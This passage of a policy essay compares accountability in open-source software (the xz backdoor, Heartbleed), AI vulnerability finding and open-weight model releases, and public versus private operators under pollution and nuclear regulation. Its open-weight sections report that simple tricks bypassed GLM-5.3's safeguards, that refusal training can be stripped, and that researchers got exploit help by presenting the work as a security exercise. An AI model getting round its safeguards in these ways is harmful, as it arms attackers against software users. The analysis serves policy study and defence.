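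Disclosure therefore took about one day, compared with more than 14 months for Boeing's faulty warning light. The backdoor had been in circulation for almost five weeks, but only in development and test versions of the major distributions, and nobody is known to have used it.

People could also stop the backdoor from spreading further, even though copies were already out. Debian went back to an older version on the day of Freund's private warning. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site that hosted the project, suspended both maintainers' accounts and restored Collin's on 2 April. These organisations control what most people install, so they can limit the spread of dangerous software in a way that nobody can with published virus research. This would have been much harder a few months later, when administrators might have had to update millions of servers one by one.

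### Do many readers make code safer?

In the 1990s the programmer Eric Raymond gave the best-known argument for open code: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". More readers make it likelier that at least one will find a flaw, just as more laboratories make it likelier that at least one will publish a dangerous result, except that here one person acting alone is helpful. If each reader has an independent 0.1% chance of noticing a flaw, a thousand readers have a 63% chance of finding it, while five have a chance of about 0.5%. Very few people may actually read the code of a dull, reliable compression library, and each potential reader may also assume that somebody else has checked it.

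Openness clearly helped Freund, who did not work on xz and needed nobody's permission to examine it. With a closed product, he could have done little more than report the slow login to the manufacturer. In 2020 attackers hid a backdoor in updates to SolarWinds' closed network software, and about nine months passed before one of its customers, a security firm, found it while investigating a break-in to the firm's own systems. Two cases prove little, though, especially since Freund noticed the xz backdoor because it ran slowly.

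Freund also started from a symptom and read the code afterwards. Part of the backdoor was only in the packaged releases, so reading the public source code would not have been enough (Hackaday, *Security Alert*, 2024). In early March, tests on Red Hat's versions of Linux had already produced errors caused by the backdoor, but Tan covered them up with a false explanation and a new release. If Freund had been using an ordinary version of Debian, or had ignored a half-second delay, the backdoor might well have spread.

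*S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) describes a government meeting where participants observed that users of closed software have to trust the seller, while users of open software trust the code and the process that produced it. At xz, that process had come to depend on Tan, who was approving Tan's own work, and nobody had a duty to check it. Boeing's authorised representatives had a similar conflict of interest, but the FAA was legally responsible for supervising them.

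### Heartbleed

A more damaging flaw had exposed the same weakness ten years earlier. A contributor to OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts traffic between browsers and websites, made an honest mistake, and the developer who reviewed the change missed it. The flaw, later named Heartbleed, went out in a release in March 2012. It let strangers read fragments of a server's memory, which could include passwords. By one estimate, it affected about half a million websites.

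The Heartbleed flaw was in OpenSSL's public code for two years before anyone reported it. Researchers at Google and at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, found it independently while looking for flaws as part of their jobs. OpenSSL's developers announced it on 7 April 2014, within a week of hearing from Google. Within days of the announcement, somebody had used it to steal about 900 people's social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency.

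At the time, the foundation behind OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations, and only one person worked on the code full-time. Technology companies then pledged several million dollars to important free software, which allowed OpenSSL to hire developers, but eight years later Collin was still maintaining xz without pay.

Funding might have given Collin enough time to maintain xz without Tan's help. It would not necessarily have exposed Tan, who was doing good work and would have been an obvious person to hire. Funding would more likely have prevented Heartbleed, because a second careful reviewer might have caught the mistake. In both cases, large companies used the software for free, and nobody could make them pay for its upkeep or hold the volunteers responsible for its failures. Accountability was weak in an unusual way, because the people doing the work were not the ones profiting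 from it.

### AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

AI now provides many of the code readers that Raymond's argument depends on. Anthropic's Mythos model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg, according to daily.dev's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing CVE count is still guesswork*. Anyone could have read that code during those years. Attackers can search it too, some of them with open-weight models, so there is a good case for defenders to find such flaws first.

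Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to do this on a large scale. By 2 November its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

The figure of 217 probably makes the maintainers look slower than they are. Anthropic also publishes a count of 629, which includes every reported flaw that maintainers have since patched, whether or not they replied (Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*). Patrick Garrity, in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), emphasises that the ledger gained only 15 fixes in two months. But the broader count was 421 in September (Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*), so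 it rose by 208 over roughly the same period. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

The backlog is growing even by the broader count. The May figures below come from a mailing list message that quotes Anthropic's dashboard (Openwall, 2026), and the November figures from Anthropic (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
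| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates maintainers patched about three of these flaws a day, while the number of reports grew by about 21 a day. At that rate of patching, they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. Some reports will turn out not to need a fix, which would shorten that time.

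### Who has to check the reports

Anthropic hired six security firms to verify what its models found, but the firms could not keep up. Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws by October. It now offers projects free scans and sends unchecked findings to maintainers who ask for them. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports, or 63%, had reached maintainers without an independent check.

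Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he says that each report takes hours or days to assess and rarely includes a fix. If the average report takes half a working day, 5,087 of them would occupy one full-time person for about ten years. Most AI-written reports to curl were nonsense in 2025. They have since become much better, but he finds that good reports take longer to assess than bad ones.

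Curl had published 34 Anthropic reports by early November. Its maintainers judged that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones, and the other nine were still pending. Cornelißen notes that since 26 October curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public. Its maintainers no longer have to handle these reports confidentially, but attackers can read about the flaws before they are fixed.

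*The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026) reports that PHP, a programming language behind nearly 70% of websites, depends on a small number of volunteers. On 21 October, PHP's developers rushed out fixes for two critical flaws after identifiers for them leaked. *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a shortage of specialists and the habit of deciding by consensus had delayed work on one of the flaws for months. Consensus helped the biologists of 1974 stop their experiments, but it hinders a community that has to act quickly.

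AI may eventually do more of the repairs. Gooding (2026), in *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*, reports that Anthropic's new scanner proposes fixes for the flaws it finds. However, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, found that two models asked to repair six complicated flaws rarely produced a complete fix and sometimes changed how the software behaved. Both models date from before autumn 2026 and newer ones may do better, but someone who knows the code still has to approve the fixes.

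The companies that find the flaws could do more of the checking before they report them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. This produces far fewer reports, but the companies do the work of weeding out the bad ones. Anthropic has also pledged $100 million in credits for using its models and $4 million in donations for open-source security, according to 量子位's *Claude狂挖3.8万个漏洞，竟然管挖不管埋？* (2026) ("Claude digs up 38,000 flaws but won't bury them?"). Split equally among the 680 projects that had received reports, the donations would come to less than $6,000 each.

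The load on maintainers could also make another Jia Tan more likely. A Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers found that burnout was the biggest worry on large projects (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). Collin's exhaustion gave Tan an opening, and an attacker could now use AI to write years' worth of useful patches for many projects at once. AI might also help catch such an attacker, since three in four maintainers in the survey already use it to vet contributions. But warnings only help if they reach an honest person, and for the year before the backdoor was discovered, Google's automated bug reports about xz went to Tan.

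## Open communities: open-weight AI models

When Debian withdrew the backdoored version of xz, its users were glad to be rid of it. A company that publishes a model's weights can't rely on the same cooperation, because criminals who have a copy want to keep it unchanged. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, a model that can turn software flaws into working attacks without human help. AI-assisted attacks rose sharply that autumn, and people disagree about how much of the rise to blame on open models.

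### What a developer gives up

A company that keeps its weights private runs the model on its own servers, so it can screen requests, ban users, correct faults or withdraw the model. It permanently loses this control when it publishes the weights, as explained in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models. The model is still trained to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily. Whoever runs a copy also becomes responsible for monitoring it, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. Criminals have no reason to do this monitoring, although an operator such as a bank may do it well.

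Z.ai knew that GLM-5.3 could be dangerous. It held the weights back for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these protections, only the training is part of the weights, so anyone who runs the model themselves can leave out the screening and monitoring.

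Others can remove that training quickly. As of 30 October, the weights of another Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, were due for release in early November. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that by 11 November somebody was advertising an "unrestricted" version on Hugging Face.

Outside testers can examine an open model much more freely than METR could examine OpenAI's, but usually only after its release. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, finished assessing Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, on 8 July, 22 days after its release. It published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, about three weeks after Z.ai released the weights. By then, nobody could have recalled the model if CAISI had found an intolerable danger.

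### About half a year behind

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) begins its timeline of important open-weight models in February 2023 with Llama, from the American company Meta. The entries for February to August 2026 all come from two Chinese companies, Z.ai, which makes GLM, and Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi. American companies have since released stronger open models, including Amazon's Ergo on 1 December. *Podcast #21* (Lambert, 2026) puts Ergo at about 38 on an index of general ability, between GLM-5.3 in the low 30s and Kimi K3.1 Pro in the low 40s.

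The best closed models are still ahead of open ones. Epoch AI, a research group, found that open models trailed by an average of four months in general ability in early 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag in hacking for the open model GLM-5.3.

| Open model | Tester | Skill | Comparable closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
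| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | AISI | Long simulated break-ins | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | General ability | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Barry | Index of hacking ability | The best of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Because open models lag behind the best closed ones, defenders have time to use the closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so defenders' time seems to have shrunk.

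### The marginal-risk test

A criminal who breaks into a company with GLM-5.3 might have managed it with a closed model or ordinary hacking tools. The marginal-risk test therefore asks how much harm the open model adds:

marginal risk = expected harm with the open model − expected harm without it

In the second term, attackers still have everything else, including closed models, older open models and their own skills. The first term must account for attacks that defenders prevent with the open model, so the result can be negative.

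When Mozilla repairs a flaw in its Firefox browser, the repair becomes public before users receive it, and attackers can use it to help find the flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an attempt to exploit this gap with GLM-5.3. Researchers at Epoch AI gave the model up to 48 hours, and it succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, producing a web page that could steal files from anyone who visited it. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed, although the researchers spent around $100,000 on them.

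Skilled attackers with enough time, and people with special access to frontier models, could already have done this, so GLM-5.3 offers them little except a lower price. It makes more difference to less skilled people, whom a closed model might have refused. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, report that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but never worked on safeguarded Claude models. They published this for Anthropic, which sells Claude, so they have an interest in the comparison. However, AISI, which has no model to sell, also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open models.

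The $1,000 figure makes the attack look easier than it was. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment. Spread over six versions, that comes to about $17,000 each, and a newcomer's costs would probably fall between $1,000 and $17,000. The newcomer would then have to get people to visit the page. Firefox gets updates every week, so an attack that took two days to prepare would be useful for about five days.

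GLM-5.3 therefore adds some risk in this example, mostly by letting less skilled people with a moderate budget carry out an expert's attack. The experiment harmed nobody and made Firefox safer. The latest attacks also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported and Mozilla fixed on 27 October.

The attacks worked partly because of poor screening, not only because the weights were public. The researchers ran GLM-5.3 through commercial providers, including Z.ai itself, and presented the work as a security exercise. No provider's safeguards stopped them, so a closed model screened as poorly would have been just as useful to an attacker.

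Other tests of GLM-5.3 measured its capabilities but not who would use them. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in simulations by the security firm Irregular, a record for an openly available model. Anthropic's researchers found that it exploited known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. A low success rate is not very reassuring when attempts are easy to repeat. If attempts were independent, ten of them would have a 72% chance of producing at least one success, though in practice some flaws are much harder to exploit than others.

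### The attacks of autumn 2026

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) traces the nickname "Black October" to a large number of newly disclosed critical flaws in software such as PHP and GitLab. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports that the number of flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of flaws, but because the total has doubled, the number exploited has roughly doubled too.

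The flood of bug disclosures can be explained without open models. Project Glasswing and Daybreak, a similar OpenAI project, both rely on closed models. People could also find many of the same bugs without these advanced models, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

The attacks themselves give more reason to suspect open models. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. The centre said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had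 seen.

Attackers could also buy resold access to closed models, so some of these attacks would have happened without open models. But the company that runs a closed model can cut off resellers it discovers, which is impossible with a downloaded copy. Removing open models would probably have reduced or slowed the attacks, but nobody has published figures showing by how much.

The timing fits the release of GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, but it also fits the growing number of published patches, each of which could reveal a flaw to attackers. Both may have contributed, with closed models finding flaws and open models making them easier to exploit before users updated. If so, the marginal risk of an open model depends partly on how fast people install patches.

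### Models without refusals

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed, Stokel-Walker reported in November. That is about 0.2% of the more than 3 million models on the site. The count is a poor measure of danger because it predates GLM-5.3 and includes models of any ability, and one capable model with thousands of users could matter more than all the others.

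Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering everyone models with the safeguards already removed goes further. By the marginal-risk test, these models add little risk from skilled criminals and more from people who couldn't or wouldn't do this themselves. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, says the tool only turns a model into "an answering machine". Some users have honest reasons to use such models, such as security researchers who need answers that a cautious model may refuse to give.

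### Was it a disaster?

In early October, Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic's Mythos had accidentally become an open-weight model in April. He thought there would have been more attacks, but that this would have looked like an acceleration of existing trouble. His evidence was that little seemed to have changed more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3, which he considered equally capable.

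This comparison has several problems. GLM-5.3 may be weaker than Mythos, since Barry's lag puts it level with closed models of January or February, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Defenders had also had almost five months to use Mythos before the weights of GLM-5.3 came out, and Fasano and colleagues credit them with finding more than 10,000 flaws through that programme. A leak in April would have given attackers the model before most of that work. However, maintainers have patched only a small share of what Anthropic reported, so the head start may have helped less than the number of findings suggests. A month is also a short time in which to judge, given that the SolarWinds backdoor went unnoticed for about nine months.

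By 30 October Lambert "largely" stood by the argument but was "nervous about it", and doubted that "fine" was the right word for the costly changes the software industry would have to make. Critics had replied that AI safety researchers never predicted a true disaster. Lambert quoted the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who had said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states "would be an actual disaster". Lambert conceded, however, that others had made more reasonable predictions of instability.

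Some had already taken the opposite view of open models. In July, Saxe warned in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals could run teams of hacking agents privately, where no company would see them. Uren (2026) wrote in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that it was already too late to keep such abilities from malicious users.

The British report in November describes something closer to the acceleration Lambert predicted than to a disaster. It also fits part of Saxe's warning, because attackers were using cheap open models. Neither writer can claim much from three months of evidence, especially as the models keep improving.

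### The case for openness

Closed models can refuse to help defenders respond to an attack. Hugging Face had to analyse the July break-in with an open-weight model because commercial models refused. Z.ai argues that small security teams and volunteer developers should also have advanced tools, instead of depending on a few companies to grant access.

Open models are also often cheaper, which helps attackers as well as legitimate users. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, against $85 with the comparable Claude models. A hospital or bank can also run an open model without sending confidential data to anyone. Because a released model cannot be recalled, no company can later change or retire the copy that the hospital or bank relies on.

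Independent researchers benefit as well, because some safety research requires access to the weights. AISI uses open models for this purpose.

Openness can also limit the concentration of power. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restricting advanced models risks concentrating power in a few companies and American agencies while leaving vulnerable computer systems unfixed. The companies that want restrictions also have a commercial motive. Lawfare reports an anonymous source's claim that every three to five months, leading AI companies or their allies lobby the Trump administration to ban open-weight models.

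This argument is strongest while open models stay close to the frontier. A company with a much stronger private model would still have an advantage over everyone limited to older open models. If METR is right that Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast as before, a six-month lag covers about twice as much progress, so open models would be a weaker check on the leading companies even if the lag didn't grow.

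Thinking Machines Lab, which publishes its own models, proposes a compromise in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). It would release each model in stages and choose the most open option supported by evidence about the model's abilities and defenders' readiness. The company is also studying whether developers can separate dangerous skills from general intelligence. Releasing a model in stages leaves more time to stop, as holding back a biology paper does. But the developer would still make the decision, and developers usually gain from publishing.

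### Developer, modifier, host and user

Suppose a criminal downloads a copy of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed from Hugging Face and uses it to rob a company. The criminal is the most clearly guilty, but may be anonymous and abroad. The person who removed the safeguards may be known only by a username and can say that the model has legitimate uses.

Z.ai built the model's cybersecurity ability and could have kept the weights private. It released them under the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That licence allows almost any use and disclaims liability. Amazon attached an acceptable use policy to Ergo. The policy could help Amazon act against a business customer but would do little to deter a criminal. It would be reasonable to ask whether Z.ai tested its model properly before an irreversible release, but no outside body had the power to demand a satisfactory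 answer. Holding Z.ai responsible for every crime committed with the model would be excessive, since makers of general-purpose tools rarely bear such liability.

Hugging Face can remove a model from its site, much as GitHub suspended the maintainers of xz, but people who have already downloaded the model keep their copies. Its rules prohibit models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or write malicious code. In early October it took down a copy of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for offensive hacking. Other models with similar descriptions stayed up, and the company did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference. The problem extends beyond hacking. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that seven of nine leading image tools on the site would undress a woman in response to a plain request.

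On 3 September Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promises that the site will remain open to models from every developer. Courts and regulators can reach a large American company more easily than someone who modifies models anonymously, and Nvidia can afford more moderators. But Nvidia also sells the chips on which many of these models run, so it has a reason to keep many models available.

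### China's draft export controls

Z.ai alone decided when to publish GLM-5.3, but the Chinese government may take a larger part in such decisions. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. It exempts technology that open-source releases or papers have already made public, which is sensible because no export rule could undo the release of GLM-5.3. Later open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

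A licence would let officials stop a dangerous release before copies spread, much as the Dutch government could have stopped the bird flu paper. It is unclear whether they would use it for safety. The commerce ministry names preventing misuse as one aim and says most AI technology will remain freely exportable. Simplified licensing would also give open releases a lighter review, even though they are harder to undo than deployment on a company's own servers abroad. Chinese rules would not bind Amazon or other American developers, and attackers need only one of them to publish a capable model.

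## Public and private operators of the same technology compared

Boeing and Hanford differed in so many ways that comparing them cannot show whether companies or governments are safer owners. A better test compares different owners running similar plants under the same rules. In the United States, governments own some power plants, hospitals and waterworks, and companies own others. The country's nuclear reactors provide a related test, because around 2000 about half of them passed to owners that made money in a different way.

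### Power plants, hospitals and waterworks

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) uses records from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the federal regulator of air pollution and drinking water. The air pollution data cover 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11% of the plants and 18% of the hospitals. The drinking water data cover 4,277 utilities from 2010 to 2013, each serving at least 10,000 people. Governments owned 89% of these utilities.

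They chose these industries because public and private operators do much the same work in them. A city's hospital, for example, has the same kind of boilers as a private company's hospital. Comparing operators across all industries would have meant setting city incinerators against company aluminium smelters, which have little in common. They also adjusted for other things that might explain a difference, including the facility's size or output, its earlier violations and penalties, local poverty and unemployment, and differences between states and years.

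| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any air violation during the year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious air violation during the year | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Water: health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Water: monitoring violations | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction after an air violation | 1% less likely | No |
| Fine after an air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
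| Formal action after a water violation | 3 percentage points less likely | No |

The differences between public and private operators are consistent but small in absolute terms. In a typical year about 5% of the plants and hospitals had a serious violation, so a 20% increase means roughly one more violator per hundred facilities. For water utilities, the difference is one extra health violation per utility every fifty years.

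Monitoring violations are more common than health violations. They include failing to take enough water samples, test them properly or report problems quickly. Konisky and Teodoro consider them a better measure of management, because health violations also depend on how dirty the source water is, which a utility cannot control.

Across all types of facility in the air study, public ones still did worse, but the difference was no longer significant. The result therefore applies to power plants and hospitals and may not hold for public ownership in general. Public hospitals also often take patients whom other hospitals turn away, which makes them harder to run, and figures on local poverty may not fully capture that difficulty.

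### Why a fine works differently on a government

Konisky and Teodoro explain the gap by comparing the cost of obeying a rule with the cost of breaking it. Their reasoning amounts to saying that an operator complies if

C < pF + R

where C is the cost of complying, p is the chance of a penalty, F is its size and R is any other loss that follows, such as customers who leave.

They expect public ownership to change three of these terms. C is higher because the head of a city waterworks has to persuade politicians to raise water bills to pay for a new filter, while a company can usually pass the cost on to its customers. R is lower because the waterworks has no competitor. And p is lower because regulators sympathise with other public servants, depend on some of the services public agencies provide, and more often lose when an agency appeals.

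Suppose a filter costs $1 million, the fine for not having one is $4 million, and there are no other losses. A company with a 30% chance of being fined expects to lose $1.2 million without the filter, so it buys one. An agency with a 20% chance expects to lose only $0.8 million, so it doesn't buy one. The political difficulty of finding the money gives the agency another reason not to.

Both fines are the same size in this example, but a company's owners pay theirs out of profits, while taxpayers or customers pay a public agency's. These are the people the regulator is trying to protect, and the agency manager who broke the rule may lose nothing. The regulator's strongest threat, closure, is hardly credible against a city's only water supply. Konisky and Teodoro point out that the EPA could not put the US Navy out of business.

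An agency can also ask politicians to change the rule. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, wanted to build the Tellico Dam despite laws protecting the environment and endangered species. It lost before regulators and in the courts, then won when Congress exempted the dam. Companies also lobby for exemptions, but they do so from outside the government.

This explanation fits the violation rates better than the penalties, since only the difference in fines was statistically significant. Konisky and Teodoro argue that the other two differences still count because their data cover nearly every facility rather than a sample. This argument is only partly convincing. Although complete records remove the risk of an unrepresentative sample, luck still affects which violators a regulator punishes in a given year. The records also contain no information about motives, and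 Konisky and Teodoro call for case studies of how regulators decide.

Konisky warned against treating the results as a simple argument for privatisation, which can reduce accountability, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*. Teodoro and Konisky (2015), in *Environmental Regulation*, list privatisation as one possible remedy, alongside subsidies for compliance, stronger leadership in the agencies and different incentives for regulators.

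### How owners respond to punishment

Government facilities committed fewer violations of water pollution law after regulators punished them, while private facilities showed no significant change, according to the University of Kansas' *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*. The economists Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson followed 2,515 large facilities in six states month by month from 1997 to 2016. Governments owned 1,787 of them, mostly municipal sewage works. The result is the opposite of what we would expect if fines hardly mattered to public agencies.

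One possible reason is that public managers care about things other than money, such as their reputation with voters and colleagues. Another is that the penalties were too small to matter to companies. Companies may already have been responding to the general threat of punishment, in which case an actual penalty would change little. The study measured only what happened after a facility was itself punished, so it cannot show that companies ignore enforcement.

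Earnhart and Jacobson also found no single pattern for public ownership. Municipal sewage works broke pollution limits more often than private facilities but reported violations much more diligently. Other government facilities, such as hospitals and power plants, broke the limits less often than private ones. Konisky and Teodoro found that public hospitals and power plants violated the air pollution law more often than private ones, and that public water utilities did worse at monitoring. Apparently the industry and the rule matter at least as much as the owner, and public operators are not consistently more secretive or more open about ordinary faults.

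In *Regulating Government*, Davies and Probst (2001) report that public bodies were more likely than private ones to violate the same water pollution law and made up two-thirds of the large facilities in significant breach of it. But governments owned 71% of the facilities in the six states Earnhart and Jacobson studied, so the two-thirds share doesn't necessarily mean that public facilities are worse at complying.

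### Reactors that changed hands

In the late 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that sell power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Hausman (2014) tested this in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, using difference-in-differences.

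The method uses the unsold reactors to estimate what would have happened to the sold reactors if they had not been sold. In this invented example, each group has the same number of reactors.

| | Incidents before the sales | Incidents after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold reactors | 50 | 30 | −20 |
| Unsold reactors | 40 | 32 | −8 |

Looking only at the sold reactors would credit the sales with preventing 20 incidents. But incidents also fell by 8 at the unsold reactors, perhaps because the whole industry was improving. The method subtracts that shared improvement:

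−20 − (−8) = −12

The estimated effect of the sales is therefore 12 fewer incidents. This estimate is right only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the sales. If buyers had picked reactors that were already improving quickly, the estimate would wrongly include that improvement as an effect of the new ownership.

Hausman looked at four signs of trouble: unplanned changes in a reactor's power that indicate a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and workers' exposure to radiation. In a summary for the London School of Economics, she writes that all four fell at the sold reactors relative to the others. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. Electricity production at the sold reactors also rose after the sales, by about 10 percentage points according to research by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram that Hausman cites.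 That increase might have been expected to cause more incidents.

She suggests that the incentive to make a profit was also an incentive to operate safely. A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so nearly everything it earns from an extra hour of operation is profit. At $60 per megawatt-hour, for example, a 1,000-megawatt reactor that shuts down for ten days loses $14.4 million in sales, while most of its costs continue. An owner selling at market prices bears that loss, so it has a strong reason to prevent faults. Under the older system, state regulators set prices to cover a utility's costs plus a return, so customers bore much of the loss.

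The improvement is less certain than it first appeared. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis for unplanned emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods. The effect became much smaller, and it was no longer significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. Lei and Tsai did not re-examine fires or radiation exposure, and they did not find that competition made reactors more dangerous. The evidence that profit did not ruin safety is therefore stronger than the evidence that profit improved it.

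A drop in shutdowns could mean that less goes wrong, or that owners hesitate to stop a reactor that ought to stop because each day offline loses them over a million dollars. Hausman's other measures help distinguish the two, since delaying a shutdown would not reduce the number of fires.

Ownership explains only part of the nuclear industry's progress. Benson (2019) notes in *Unbundling the Atom* that reactors have become more reliable worldwide since the 1970s, and that large differences between countries remain.

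Hausman's study mainly compares private owners whose income depended on keeping a reactor running with private owners whose income depended on it much less, so the sales were also not a test of public against private ownership. She calls the sellers "public utilities", but in American usage the phrase covers any company that supplies the public with power or water, and most of the sellers were private companies with shareholders.

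### What carries over to AI

The figures of 9% and 20% don't carry over to AI laboratories because they describe mature industries with settled rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Federal Pollution Control Laws* (2026) explains that American pollution laws generally require permits and detailed records, and that the EPA checks compliance. Frontier AI developers have no comparable permits to violate, and no government is known to train a frontier model, so there is no known public laboratory to compare with the private ones.

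The data also cover a narrow range of public operators. Local governments owned 302 of the 346 public power plants and 3,605 of the 3,797 public water utilities. Unlike the Atomic Energy Commission at Hanford, a town's waterworks cannot classify its test results. Davies and Probst call the Department of Energy's nuclear sites the worst hazardous waste problem in the country, but no company made plutonium for weapons on its own account, so the sites have no private counterpart. The studies include no weapons programmes. They also include no open communities, which are groups of volunteers with no plant to inspect and often no income from which to pay a fine.

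Catastrophes are too rare for this kind of study. Suppose one group of 50 reactors averages one meltdown per 10,000 reactor-years and another group of 50 averages two. Over ten years each group runs for 500 reactor-years, and there is an 86% chance that neither has a meltdown, so the more dangerous group would usually have the same record as the safer one. Hausman therefore has to assume that small incidents and disasters rise and fall together, which is plausible for reactors but largely untested for AI.

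The argument about penalties applies to AI better than the numbers do, because it concerns budgets and politics more than technology. If a federal agency ran a frontier AI project, a fine would only move money within the government. A power to stop training, like Naval Reactors' power to stop a crew from running its reactor, would be more useful. Earnhart and Jacobson's results give some hope that public managers would respond to enforcement if anyone carried it out.

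A company's incentive to prevent accidents depends largely on whether an accident stops its income. A faulty reactor earns nothing while it is shut, and a regulator can keep it shut. Hausman thinks her result depends on that regulator. Commercial aviation, which is mostly private and very safe, has regulators with similar powers. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 covered training and testing, not the sale of models already in use. The company lost research time, which matters in a race, but a racing company also wants every pause to be short.

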